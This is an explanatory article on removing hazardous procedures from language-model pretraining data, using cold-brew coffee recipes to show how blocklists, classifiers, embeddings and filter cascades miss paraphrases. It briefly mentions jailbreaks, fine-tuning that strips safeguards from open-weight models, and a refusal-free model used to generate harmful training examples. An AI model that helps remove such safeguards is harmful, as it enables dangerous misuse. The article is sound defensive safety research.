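# Finding and removing dangerous procedures in pretraining data beyond keyword blocklists

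## What the filter must find, and why word lists miss it

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text from the material a language model first learns from. Developers use it to remove duplicates, personal data, pornography and hate speech, and some now also use it to remove text that tells a reader how to do something dangerous. The simplest tool is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases whose presence flags a document. A computer can check a page against a blocklist with very little computation. But blocklists easily miss instructions, as a recipe for cold coffee can illustrate.

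### The corpus and the case for filtering it

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a model first learns, before any further tuning. Developers gather most of it from the public web, clean it, and train the model on it with an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training procedure does not separate out passages the model shouldn't learn, so the model can learn anything in the corpus.

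Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a filtered snapshot of the web from April 2019. Recent corpora are some two hundred times larger, with 32 and 33 trillion tokens for two DeepSeek models, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. DeepSeek's model card describes the sources only in outline, as licensed data and filtered public internet data. Nobody could read this much, since even C4 would take more than eleven years at one document a second.

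Filtering dangerous procedures out of pretraining data is worth the effort because the usual ways of suppressing them later leave the knowledge in the model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests or screen what users type, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse. Suppression is even less reliable for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their trained parameters, and developers can't recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance*, citing earlier work, that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing safeguards on such models.

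EleutherAI's post *Deep Ignorance* gives the intuition for starting earlier: a model that never learned the dangerous material has little to offer even when fully jailbroken. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise argue for shaping a model's capabilities during pretraining, because adversaries easily bypass later methods. One such method, "unlearning", tries to delete a capability from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues grant that it can make models substantially safer, but add that researchers have so far struggled to make it robust.

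A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, as EleutherAI concedes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of documents, than against general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. If this hypothesis is right, filtering should work relatively well against dangerous procedures, which seem to be precise knowledge of this kind.

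A filter also has to work correctly before training starts. Dodge and colleagues recount that the developers of GPT-3 found a bug in one of their filters only after they had trained the model. Retraining would have cost too much, so the developers studied the bug's effects instead. That filter was meant to catch test questions that had leaked into the training data, but dangerous instructions that a filter missed would likewise stay in the model.

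### Facts and procedures

Cold-brew coffee takes about twelve hours. That is a fact, and a person could know it without being able to make the drink. The procedure has more parts:

- a goal: a jug of cold coffee
- steps: grind, steep, strain
- materials: beans and water
- conditions: the water is cold, and the steeping lasts twelve hours
- an order: straining before steeping gets you nothing

A hazardous procedure is a set of steps that, if followed, would help someone cause serious harm. Histories, news reports and parliamentary debates can be full of facts about a dangerous subject without containing any such steps. A filter that removes everything on the subject removes a good deal of harmless knowledge along with the instructions.

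Word lists catch facts more easily than procedures because a fact is usually about something with a name, which a list can match. The steps of a procedure are mostly plain verbs and quantities. "Grind" and "twelve hours" appear in many harmless pages, so listing them would flag those pages too. Instructions also leave out whatever the reader can fill in, so a recipe may say just "strain" without saying what to strain. A program that only checks which words are present ignores the order of the steps, which is part of what makes them a procedure.

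This argument is based on how people word instructions, and the leading measurements do not show whether it is correct. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that tests factual knowledge related to biological risk. They say it does not directly evaluate what a model could help someone do. A filter could score well on it and still leave usable instructions in the corpus.

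### One recipe, five versions

Suppose a developer wants to remove every page that explains how to make cold brew, and uses a blocklist of the words "coffee", "beans" and "grounds". The filter removes any page that contains an exact match for at least one of these words. The table shows the results for five versions of the recipe, the last of which is split across two pages, and for one page of farming news.

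| Page | Text | Listed words | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | Grind the coffee beans. Steep the grounds in cold water for twelve hours. Strain. | 3 | Yes |
| 2. Paraphrase | Mill some dark-roast arabica, let the powder soak in a jug of unheated water for half a day, and pour it through a sieve. | 0 | No |
| 3. Another order | Straining comes last. Before that, the grounds steep in cold water for twelve hours, and before that you grind the beans. | 2 | Yes |
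| 4. Without the usual nouns | Grind them coarsely, steep in cold water for twelve hours, strain, and drink what comes through. | 0 | No |
| 5a. Split, first page | Grind the beans coarsely and tip them into a jar. Part two has the rest. | 1 | Yes |
| 5b. Split, second page | Fill the jar from part one with cold water, leave it for twelve hours, then strain. | 0 | No |
| Farming news | Frost ruined much of the valley's coffee, and the price of beans doubled by spring. | 2 | Yes |

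The list catches the reordered version, but only because it ignores order. It misses the paraphrase and the version without nouns, although anyone could make the drink from either. It removes the half of the split recipe about grinding and leaves the half with the water, the time and the straining. It also deletes the farming news, although nobody could learn to make anything from it.

The farming page is a false positive, a page that the filter flagged but that does not belong to the target. Pages 2, 4 and 5b are false negatives, target pages that the filter missed. Precision is the share of flagged pages that belong to the target. The filter flagged four pages and three of them belong, so precision is 75%. Recall is the share of target pages that the filter flags. If both halves of the split recipe count as target pages, there are six, and the filter flagged three of them, so recall is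 50%.

One could treat the number of different listed words on a page as a score. The threshold is then the score above which the developer removes a page, and moving it changes the results:

| Threshold | Targets flagged | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one listed word is enough) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 (two words needed) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 67% | 33% |
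| 2 (all three needed) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 17% |

A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. The middle row is an exception because the farming page is about coffee and uses the vocabulary as heavily as a recipe does. The pages that score zero are a bigger problem, because nearly every page on the web also scores zero on this list. A threshold low enough to remove the paraphrase would remove the whole corpus.

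Adding words to the list would catch more versions of the recipe but also remove unrelated pages. "Arabica" would catch the paraphrase. "Steep" would catch the version without nouns but also remove pages about hill walking, and "jar" would catch the second half of the split recipe but also remove pages about jam. The next paraphrase would need another word.

### Both failures at full scale

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), a paper on filtering hateful and otherwise harmful text, describes the same two failures in practice. It notes that word lists remove pages with crude slurs but miss harmful pages that avoid the listed words and flag academic or explanatory pages that use them.

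C4 shows how large the second failure can get. Its makers dropped every document that contained any word from a list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 of the dropped documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. The others included clusters on science, medicine and health, and law and politics.

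The list also removed more text from some groups of writers than others. It removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web text.

By their counts, C4 would have had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the blocklist. The list therefore removed under 8% of the documents but about 21% of the tokens, and the average removed document was more than three times as long as the average one kept. This is probably partly because a single match is enough to remove a document, and long explanatory texts have more places for a match to occur.

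A list made for one dangerous subject can do much better, at least on recall. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 biology papers that stood in for dangerous material, and a second pass cut the list to 6,178 terms. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. On a test set of scientific papers and machine-made rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles, recall was 98.0% and precision was 58.3%. Adding web pages to the test set lowered precision to 44.0% and barely changed recall.

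The added web pages all came from those the blocklist had already flagged, so none of them could count as a miss. The 98% recall figure therefore supports only the claim that the list finds text written like the papers it came from, even after a rewrite into another format. The instructions to the language model asked for terms unlikely to appear in general text, which is sensible for precision but leaves out the plain vocabulary of version 4. The test cannot measure how many pages written in that vocabulary are in the unflagged nine-tenths of the corpus.

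Some developers deliberately accept low precision. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocked entire websites, partly according to how many of a site's pages contained forbidden expressions. Its developers set the thresholds by hand and prioritized recall, knowing that many harmless sites would be blocked. This seems reasonable for dangerous instructions, since missing one dangerous page may matter more than removing a thousand harmless ones. EleutherAI came to think that filtering too little is the more common worry, after finding that removing around a tenth of the training data did little harm on most general tests. However, those tests may not detect the kind of loss that Dodge and colleagues found, and accepting lower precision doesn't help a filter catch a dangerous page that scores zero.

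Developers can't count on their ordinary cleaning to remove harmful text either. Many use a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble a respectable source. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested one trained on web pages from the OpenWebText collection. It removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had classed as harmful. Deleting the same share of sentences at random would have removed more of the harmful ones. A version trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences and kept 93.5% of the harmful ones. These tests used toxic language, but well-written instructions seem, if anything, more likely to pass a quality filter.

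Filters for particular dangers are still not routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a pretraining corpus, but leaves harm-specific detection for future training.

### Beyond word lists

Developers already combine word lists with classifiers and filters based on web addresses (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*). Three approaches to finding procedures go further than matching words.

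A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to belong to the target category, so it can use everything on the page instead of a few listed terms. Embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and then looks for texts close to a known example, so it might find version 2 from version 1. Action indexing records each action in a text, including who does it, to what and with what, so a user can search for something that is ground, then steeped in cold water, then strained, whatever the page calls it.

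All three still have trouble with version 5 if they take one page at a time, because neither page contains the whole recipe.

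## Defining a hazardous procedure and labelling examples

All three approaches rely on examples, and whoever chooses the examples needs a written definition of a dangerous procedure. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes the lack of a clear definition of "hazardous" information as a major obstacle to safeguards that don't interfere with useful science.

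### Four choices in a definition

A definition for the cold-brew filter could read: a page belongs to the target if it explains how to make cold-brew coffee in enough detail for a beginner to follow, and goes beyond what an introductory cookery course teaches. This sentence contains four choices:

- the subject: cold brew is in, hot coffee is out
- the level of detail: "soak it for a while" may be too vague to count
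- whether a reader could follow the steps from beginning to end
- what is already ordinary teaching material, and therefore stays

The choice about teaching material is probably the hardest to defend. Removing what every course teaches would deprive the model of ordinary knowledge and protect hardly anyone, because a reader can open a textbook. But nearly everything in a web corpus is public, so availability elsewhere isn't enough reason to keep a page. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose some areas of biology to remove from models even though they acknowledge that a low-skilled person could find most of that knowledge through routine online sources.

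Published definitions mostly specify a text's subject and give little guidance on whether anyone could follow the steps in it. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: green is general knowledge that a model should keep, yellow is specialist knowledge close to the hazard, and red is the hazard itself. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests only the yellow level, because a public collection of red material would help attackers. If cold brew were the hazard, a question about how coarsely to grind the beans would be yellow and the full recipe would be red.

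Li and colleagues hope that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack most of the red, since the yellow items are precursors, neighbours or components of the red ones. They accept that a model with the yellow knowledge may still be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. A filter aimed at yellow material therefore targets the parts of a procedure, and its developers have to assume that it also catches the procedure itself.

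O'Brien and colleagues took performance on the WMDP biology questions as their target and acknowledged that they did not address the grey areas. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026), which deals with specialist biology models, proposes five levels of pathogen data, ordered by how much each type would probably add to a model's dangerous capabilities. Graded labels have a practical advantage over yes-or-no labels because two developers could choose different cutoffs without relabelling the data.

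### How careful annotators disagree

Suppose two people apply the cold-brew definition to the same five pages. Both have read it carefully, and both can defend every answer.

| Page | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| A café review: "They steep it for sixteen hours and strain it twice." | No, it describes somebody else's drink | Yes, it gives the steps and the time |
| A recipe that says to steep the grounds "until it's ready" | No, the time is missing | Yes, a beginner would taste it and find out |
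| A chemistry lesson on what dissolves out of ground coffee, with a table of temperatures and times | No, it is ordinary teaching | Yes, the table has the numbers a beginner lacks |
| A recipe for cold-brew tea | No, it is about tea | Yes, anyone could swap the leaves for coffee |
| A forum answer on why a batch came out cloudy | No, it doesn't explain how to start | Yes, it fixes the step where beginners fail |

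Extra rules can settle each row. The developer might decide that a missing detail doesn't matter if a reader could find it by trial and error. The definition would then cover the second page. But such a rule also covers pages its writers didn't consider, and some of those will be borderline too.

A definition used in real experiments has the same problem. Rathi and Radford ran their experiments on medicine, which they defined as information that could be useful in a clinic. Their definition includes symptoms, treatments, the pharmaceutical industry and virology, and excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. A page on bringing down a baby's fever covers both treatment and childcare, and a page on an antidepressant's side effects covers both pharmaceuticals and psychiatry. Two annotators could follow the definition exactly and still label either page differently.

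O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label some of their examples and told it to assign borderline texts to the target. This produces consistent labels, but it also builds a preference for over-removal into the examples.

### Dual use

Knowledge is dual-use when it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. If a developer wants to remove cold brew but keep hot coffee, a page on grinding beans is dual-use, because both drinks need ground beans. Keeping the page leaves part of the unwanted recipe in the corpus, and removing it makes the model worse at hot coffee. Careful labelling can't resolve this conflict, which remains even if annotators agree perfectly about what the page contains.

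Li and colleagues addressed the problem by focusing on knowledge that is mainly useful for attack and leaving out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety protocols. They warn that this is harder in computer security, where removing knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

*BioTIER* divides the material by audience. It excludes only the highest-risk topics from training data, and these make up a minute share of biomedical knowledge. Research that is useful but open to misuse goes into a separate set, suitable for models that only legitimate scientists can use. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for companies that keep their models' parameters private, in which the public gets a filtered model and trusted users get a fully capable one. The company could make the second model by teaching the dual-use material to the filtered one, rather than training from scratch.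 O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the material out of the model and storing it in a database that the model may consult only for trusted users.

These arrangements depend on a developer who controls access. A developer who publishes a model's parameters gives everyone the same model, so the definition has to either include or exclude each dual-use page for all users. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic, calls it an open question how far filtering can target harmful information when some of it is dual-use.

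### The censorship objection

A definition of what a model shouldn't learn can cover any subject. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods for making models safe work equally well for other purposes, so a government or company could use them to remove history or political opinion. They rate pretraining filtering as the most expensive of these methods and the deepest in effect, since a model can't reproduce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later. In their account, keyword filters can remove particular facts and events fairly easily, and filters that use trained models can also remove viewpoints and abstract concepts. Improving filters for dangerous procedures could therefore also make censorship more effective.

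Some of this may already be happening. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article reporting that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information out of their training data and compile lists of politically sensitive keywords. They also cite research on Western models that censor their answers when a user writes in simplified Chinese. The developers of those models needn't have intended any censorship, because the Chinese government had already shaped the text available for training.

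Ball and Hackemann note the objection that governments have simpler means, such as banning a foreign model outright. That is true but not very reassuring, because people notice a ban, whereas a user who asks about an event and gets a vague answer may never suspect that someone removed information about it.

A better reply is to keep filtering and make it open to inspection. Ball and Hackemann themselves oppose a halt to safety research, because criminals and terrorists could use unprotected models more easily. They want developers to disclose their policies and data, at least to independent auditors, and they want enough competing models that users can go elsewhere. A narrow definition would make the auditors' work easier. Removing a page of parliamentary history is plainly a mistake or an abuse if the filter targets only steps that someone could follow to cause serious harm, but it looks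 normal if the filter targets a whole subject.

This reply is good enough for a developer who accepts inspection, but it does little against a state that writes the definition and appoints the auditors. Ball and Hackemann concede that the debate has not yet produced an answer for states that become malicious actors themselves. For models whose makers won't cooperate, they propose standard external tests for suppressed information.

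### Where labelled examples come from

In a few fields, developers can look up labels in existing databases. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a filter for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Public databases record which organism a sequence comes from and which hosts a virus infects. The researchers used these records to sort sequences into nested tiers, from all viruses down to those on government control lists, and made only ten corrections by hand. Web pages have no such records, so a person or program has to read them to label them.

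The most authoritative labels for text come from experts. Li and colleagues assembled a forget set of 24,453 biology papers whose content a model should not learn, and a retain set of 66,360 general biology papers whose content it should still learn. The forget set includes the papers behind the WMDP questions. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. Few developers could pay for this kind of work in every dangerous field.

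Expert papers also have two weaknesses as training examples. First, they are nearly all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them may not recognise the same knowledge in a forum post. Second, Li and colleagues used keywords to keep the topics of their questions out of the retain set. A classifier could therefore tell the two sets apart largely by vocabulary, which a replacement for blocklists is supposed to avoid.

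O'Brien and colleagues tried to fix the narrowness by adding two cheaper sources. Their training examples break down as follows:

| Source of the label | Target | Not target |
|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled by Li and colleagues | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Machine-made rewrites of papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages judged by a language model | 6,485 | 53,051 |

About two thirds of the target examples are rewrites, again as lectures, exams and articles, and each rewrite kept the label of its original. This is an easy way to train a classifier to recognise the same knowledge in several formats. O'Brien and colleagues also kept all versions of a paper together, so that no paper had versions in both the training and test data.

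However, the instructions for the lectures and articles required the model to keep all technical terminology. A cold-brew recipe rewritten this way would still contain "coffee", "beans" and "grounds", so the classifier would not be trained on the version that avoids those nouns. The label may also become incorrect, because an exam question drawn from a paper can test one fact and leave out whatever made the paper a concern.

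For the web pages, O'Brien and colleagues wrote a labelling prompt, adjusted it until it worked well on examples with known labels, and used a large Llama model from Meta to label about 75,000 pages. Unlike the papers and the rewrites, these are real web pages of the kind a filter will process. The model labelled only about 11% of them as target content, although the blocklist had flagged all of them and the prompt favoured the target label in borderline cases.

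The weakness of this source is that one model produces all the labels, so any quirk in the prompt affects all of them. The prompt told the model to lean towards the target for technical text about COVID. O'Brien and colleagues later found that non-technical pages about the pandemic were a common false positive of their filters, and one removed page was a news story about oil prices. They don't trace the error to the prompt, and the blocklist may be just as responsible, but a classifier can learn the labelling model's mistakes.

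Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had a model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. This method can quickly produce any number of documents, and their labels are known in advance. But a model's answers to exam questions are short, tidy and on topic, unlike most web pages. The method also requires a model that will write dangerous text on request and secure storage for the results.

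One of the classifiers they compared needs no training examples. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out what counts as harmful, and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag any text that violated it. A developer who changes the definition can edit the constitution and rerun the classifier, which is much easier than asking experts to reread thousands of papers. An outsider can also read the constitution and object to particular lines.

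On the synthetic documents this prompted classifier did best of all, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A small model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The order reversed on real pretraining data. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the pretrained model's score on dangerous questions, but adding the prompted classifier as a second step raised it slightly above that of an unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pages differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. Either explanation would be a problem for developers who rely on a written definition alone, and would make scores on synthetic documents a poor guide to which filter to use.

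These label sources all draw on Li and colleagues' work. The rewrites come from their papers, the Llama prompt was tuned on a collection built around those papers, and the harmful synthetic documents answer their WMDP questions. Both teams also tested their filtered models on WMDP questions. If the original experts left out an important kind of procedure, all of these label sources could miss it and the test scores would still look good.

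### Labels for single tokens

A label for a whole document is often too coarse. When Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked a page as medical, on average only about half of the page's tokens were medical by their finer labels. Removing the page would also discard the other half. Labelling millions of tokens by hand would be too slow, so Rathi and Radford took the token labels from a language model's internals.

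A language model internally represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual activations rarely have a meaning a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express the activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large set, and then to reconstruct the original activations from them. Because only a few latents are active at a time, many of them correspond to a recognisable theme, such as references to health.

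Rathi and Radford used a ready-made sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model wrote a short description of what each latent responds to.
2. Another model judged from each description whether the latent was medical. Rathi and Radford discarded latents whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.
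3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of the 600 latents were strongly active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above the mean.
4. They then labelled any token next to a medical one if at least one medical latent was active on it at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The rule about two latents exists because a single general one, such as a latent for health, also responds to biochemistry words that should stay. The last step turns scattered keywords into phrases, because Rathi and Radford want all of "insert the catheter" to count, not just "catheter".

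With coffee latents and invented numbers, the method would work like this on the words "hummed while the coarse grounds steeped overnight":

| Word | Coffee latents strongly active | Coffee latents active at all | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hummed | 0 | 0 | Not labelled |
| while | 0 | 0 | Not labelled |
| the | 0 | 1 | Labelled in the second round of spreading |
| coarse | 0 | 1 | Labelled in the first round |
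| grounds | 3 | 4 | Labelled at the start |
| steeped | 1 | 2 | Labelled in the first round |
| overnight | 0 | 1 | Labelled in the second round |

"Steeped" doesn't qualify by itself, since only one latent is strongly active, but it gets its label from its neighbour. The label stops spreading at "while", where no coffee latent is active. This gives the filter a phrase containing an action and a time, although only one word was distinctive enough to qualify by itself.

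Rathi and Radford admit that the labels are noisy, and they chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results. Running the method over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used it only to produce training examples for a much smaller classifier. Labelling each token separately may not be necessary, since classifiers were only slightly worse when they gave every token the label of its sentence or document instead. This is encouraging for dangerous subjects, where they think the latents of a small model might not be varied enough to label tokens accurately.

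They chose medicine as a proxy, a harmless subject that stands in for the dangerous one, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities. Medicine is convenient because licensing exams already test what a model knows about it, and biology is close enough to show whether removing medical data also damages knowledge of related subjects. But medicine is a huge subject. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, whereas *BioTIER* would exclude only a minute fraction of biomedical knowledge. The experiments in medicine can't show how well the method would find material that rare.

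The latents also track a text's topic, so they would activate on a history of coffee as readily as on a coffee recipe, unless someone found latents specific to instructions. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related gap. Their classifier finds tokens that contain medical knowledge, while the ideal filter would remove the tokens that improve a model's capabilities.

*Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, tries to label tokens by this effect. Its developers trained one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models further on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP forget set, then estimated how much each token had helped the model on WMDP biology questions. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's error measure on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. So the estimates identify tokens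 that matter for the test, but a token that helps a model answer a factual question may be of little use to someone trying to carry out the steps.

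## Classifiers that score whole documents

Once a developer has labelled examples of cold-brew pages, they can train a classifier to score unlabelled pages. A good classifier can give a high score to a recipe that never mentions coffee or beans. However, some types of classifier do this much better than others, and even the best type can't score a page if an earlier filter stops the page from reaching it.

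### From a page to a score

Most classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a program first cuts long documents into chunks. For each chunk, a typical classifier computes a number z, which is high if the chunk resembles the target examples and low if it resembles the harmless ones. A standard formula converts z to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The program then combines the chunk scores into one score for the document. Suppose a café's long blog page has four chunks that score 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0.03. The third scores high because it contains a cold-brew recipe. With a threshold of 0.5, a developer who uses the average score, 0.25, would keep the page, while one who uses the maximum, 0.94, would remove it.

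A document is usually given the score of its highest-scoring chunk when missing dangerous text is a bigger worry than removing harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues flag a document if any chunk scores above the threshold. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the highest chunk score for one of its classifiers, which detects harmful text in general.

Flagging a document when any of its chunks scores above the threshold makes false positives more likely for long documents. If a harmless chunk has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and errors are independent, a harmless document of n chunks gets flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that probability is 1% for a single-chunk document and about 39% for a book of 50 chunks. Real errors aren't independent, since a book on one subject tends to cause the same error repeatedly or not at all,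 but long documents are still more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Chunking can also split a recipe. If the grinding falls at the end of one chunk and the steeping at the start of the next, the classifier may give both chunks a low score. Overlapping or longer chunks would reduce this problem. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues chose, ModernBERT, takes 8,192 tokens at a time, and they think this is probably why it did better than two older models of the same family. A smaller model that Maini and colleagues used takes only 512.

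### Six designs and one paraphrase

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counting two versions of one classifier separately. They tested the classifiers on model-written answers to exam questions, which doesn't show how each would handle a paraphrase, but the classifiers' designs give some indication. Version 2 of the cold-brew recipe is a useful example of a paraphrase: "Mill some dark-roast arabica, let the powder soak in a jug of unheated water for half a day, and pour it through a sieve."

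**Named-entity matching** is the method closest to a blocklist. Chen and colleagues listed names that warrant extra caution and scored each document by how densely those names occur. Density is a better measure than a single match for long documents, which may mention a name once in passing. But the paraphrase still scores zero unless "arabica" is on the list.

**FastText** learns from labelled examples which words matter. It stores a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages these lists over the document, and computes a score from the average. "Soak", "jug" and "sieve" are too common for a blocklist, but each can raise the score slightly, and together they might raise it enough to flag the document. This works only if similar words occurred in the target examples. FastText ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs, so a recipe and a jumbled copy of its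 sentences get almost the same score.

Both designs have trouble when harmless pages use the same words as the target. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless knowledge in dual-use fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, and that keyword rules can't separate them. Shared concepts could also be a problem for classifiers that take meaning into account.

**Holdout loss** compares the predictions of two language models. A model's loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word before reading it, so good predictions have low loss. Chen and colleagues built a "canary model" specialised in harmful text and flagged documents that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. Averaged over all the words, the score is roughly:

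score = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the canary model

A canary trained on cold-brew recipes would learn that filtering follows soaking. After "pour it through a", the ordinary model might give "sieve" a probability of 10% and the canary 40%. Their losses would be 2.30 and 0.92, so this word would add 1.39 to the total before averaging. Holdout loss can therefore detect the order of steps, which FastText mostly misses. But unusual wording such as "mill some dark-roast" may be equally unlikely under both models and add nothing. The canary may also predict the style of its training texts better than the ordinary model does, which would raise the scores of harmless pages in that style.

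Chen and colleagues made one version of the canary by training a model further on harmful documents, and the other by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a model without the usual refusals.

**The fine-tuned constitutional classifier** is a small language model trained further on labelled harmful and harmless text. A language model represents each word according to the words around it, so it represents "strain" differently in a recipe than on a page about back pain. It has also learned from ordinary text that soaking a powder in unheated water is much the same as steeping it in cold water, so it should recognise the paraphrase unless the labelled examples trained it to rely on a few telltale nouns.

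**The prompted constitutional classifier** does not depend on examples in this way, because it applies a written constitution. Chen and colleagues also tried a second constitution that covered a different aspect of the subject. A capable model would probably recognise version 2 immediately. The classifier's errors are more likely to come from the definition, or from misreading a harmless page. Maini and colleagues prompted a smaller Llama model to rate safety from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). It gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

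The classifiers best suited to detecting paraphrases are also among those that take the most compute to run. Chen and colleagues found that the prompted classifier took too much compute to score a whole corpus, so they used the small fine-tuned classifier instead and tried combining it with other classifiers.

### Taking the higher of two scores

Two classifiers can work in parallel or in series. In parallel, both score every page, and a high score from either is enough to remove it. Maini and colleagues did this with a Qwen model prompted to rate safety and a small classifier built on embeddings. Both scored each page from 0 to 5, and the higher score was final.

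The reason for taking the higher score is recall. A page escapes only if both classifiers miss it. Maini and colleagues tested this on web pages that GPT-4o-mini had already rated, counting anything rated 1 or more as unsafe:

| Filter | Recall |
|---|---|
| Profanity word list | 3.1% |
| Embedding classifier | 77.5% |
| Prompted Qwen model | 89.4% |
| Higher of the two scores | 95.4% |

If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the share of unsafe pages missed by both would be about 2.4% (22.5% × 10.6%). The actual share was 4.6%, almost twice as high, so the classifiers tended to miss the same pages. A second classifier helps most if it works differently from the first, and combining two models trained on the same labels may catch few additional pages.

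Taking the higher score also combines the false positives. Maini and colleagues found that the combination rated too many safe pages unsafe, and its F1 score across the six safety levels was 0.36, compared with 0.41 for the embedding classifier alone. They accepted this because they cared most about keeping unsafe text out of the training data. They also favoured recall when training the classifiers by giving extra weight to mistakes on unsafe examples, up to a hundred times the normal weight for their larger embedding models.

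Chen and colleagues also tried a parallel design, in which either the fine-tuned classifier or the list of names could flag a document. Adding the list didn't consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most pages containing those names.

In a series design, or cascade, the second filter checks only the pages that the first one flags, and the developer removes only the pages that both flag. This usually improves precision and saves computation, but it lowers recall.

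### The *Deep Ignorance* cascade

O'Brien and colleagues screened documents with a list of 6,178 biology terms before applying a classifier. They had a Llama model extract the terms from the target papers and told it to leave out words that the pandemic had made common. In a second pass, the model kept only terms that were relevant to biological risk by themselves. They also dropped any term that had less than 40% of its occurrences in target papers, a cutoff they chose by testing several values on a separate set of labelled papers.

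A similar list for cold brew would exclude "coffee", because pages about hot coffee use it just as often, but might keep "cold-steeped". The 40% cutoff makes the list more specific to the target. A term that passes the cutoff can still occur more often in harmless papers than in dangerous ones, which is one reason to add a second stage.

The blocklist escalates a document to the classifier if the document contains two or more of the terms. The pretraining corpus had about 410 million documents, and the list escalated 8.42% of them, or roughly 34.5 million. The other 375 million went into the training data without further checks.

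The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed for tasks such as classification rather than writing text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. It removes escalated documents that score above its threshold and returns the rest to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used large language models to help prepare the blocklist and the labels, but did not need them for the main filtering run.

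They also trained models on data from a stricter version of the filter, which skips the second stage and removes every document the blocklist flags. The classifier therefore makes the filter more lenient. It can keep a harmless page that the blocklist flagged, but it can't remove a dangerous page that the blocklist missed.

### Moving the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5

O'Brien and colleagues used two very different thresholds for the classifier. The effect is easiest to see in the annealing data, a smaller collection of specialised and high-quality text for the last stage of training:

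| Classifier threshold | Share of all annealing documents removed | Share of escalated documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 9.36% | 100% |
| 0.0105 | 4.96% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2.02% | 22% |

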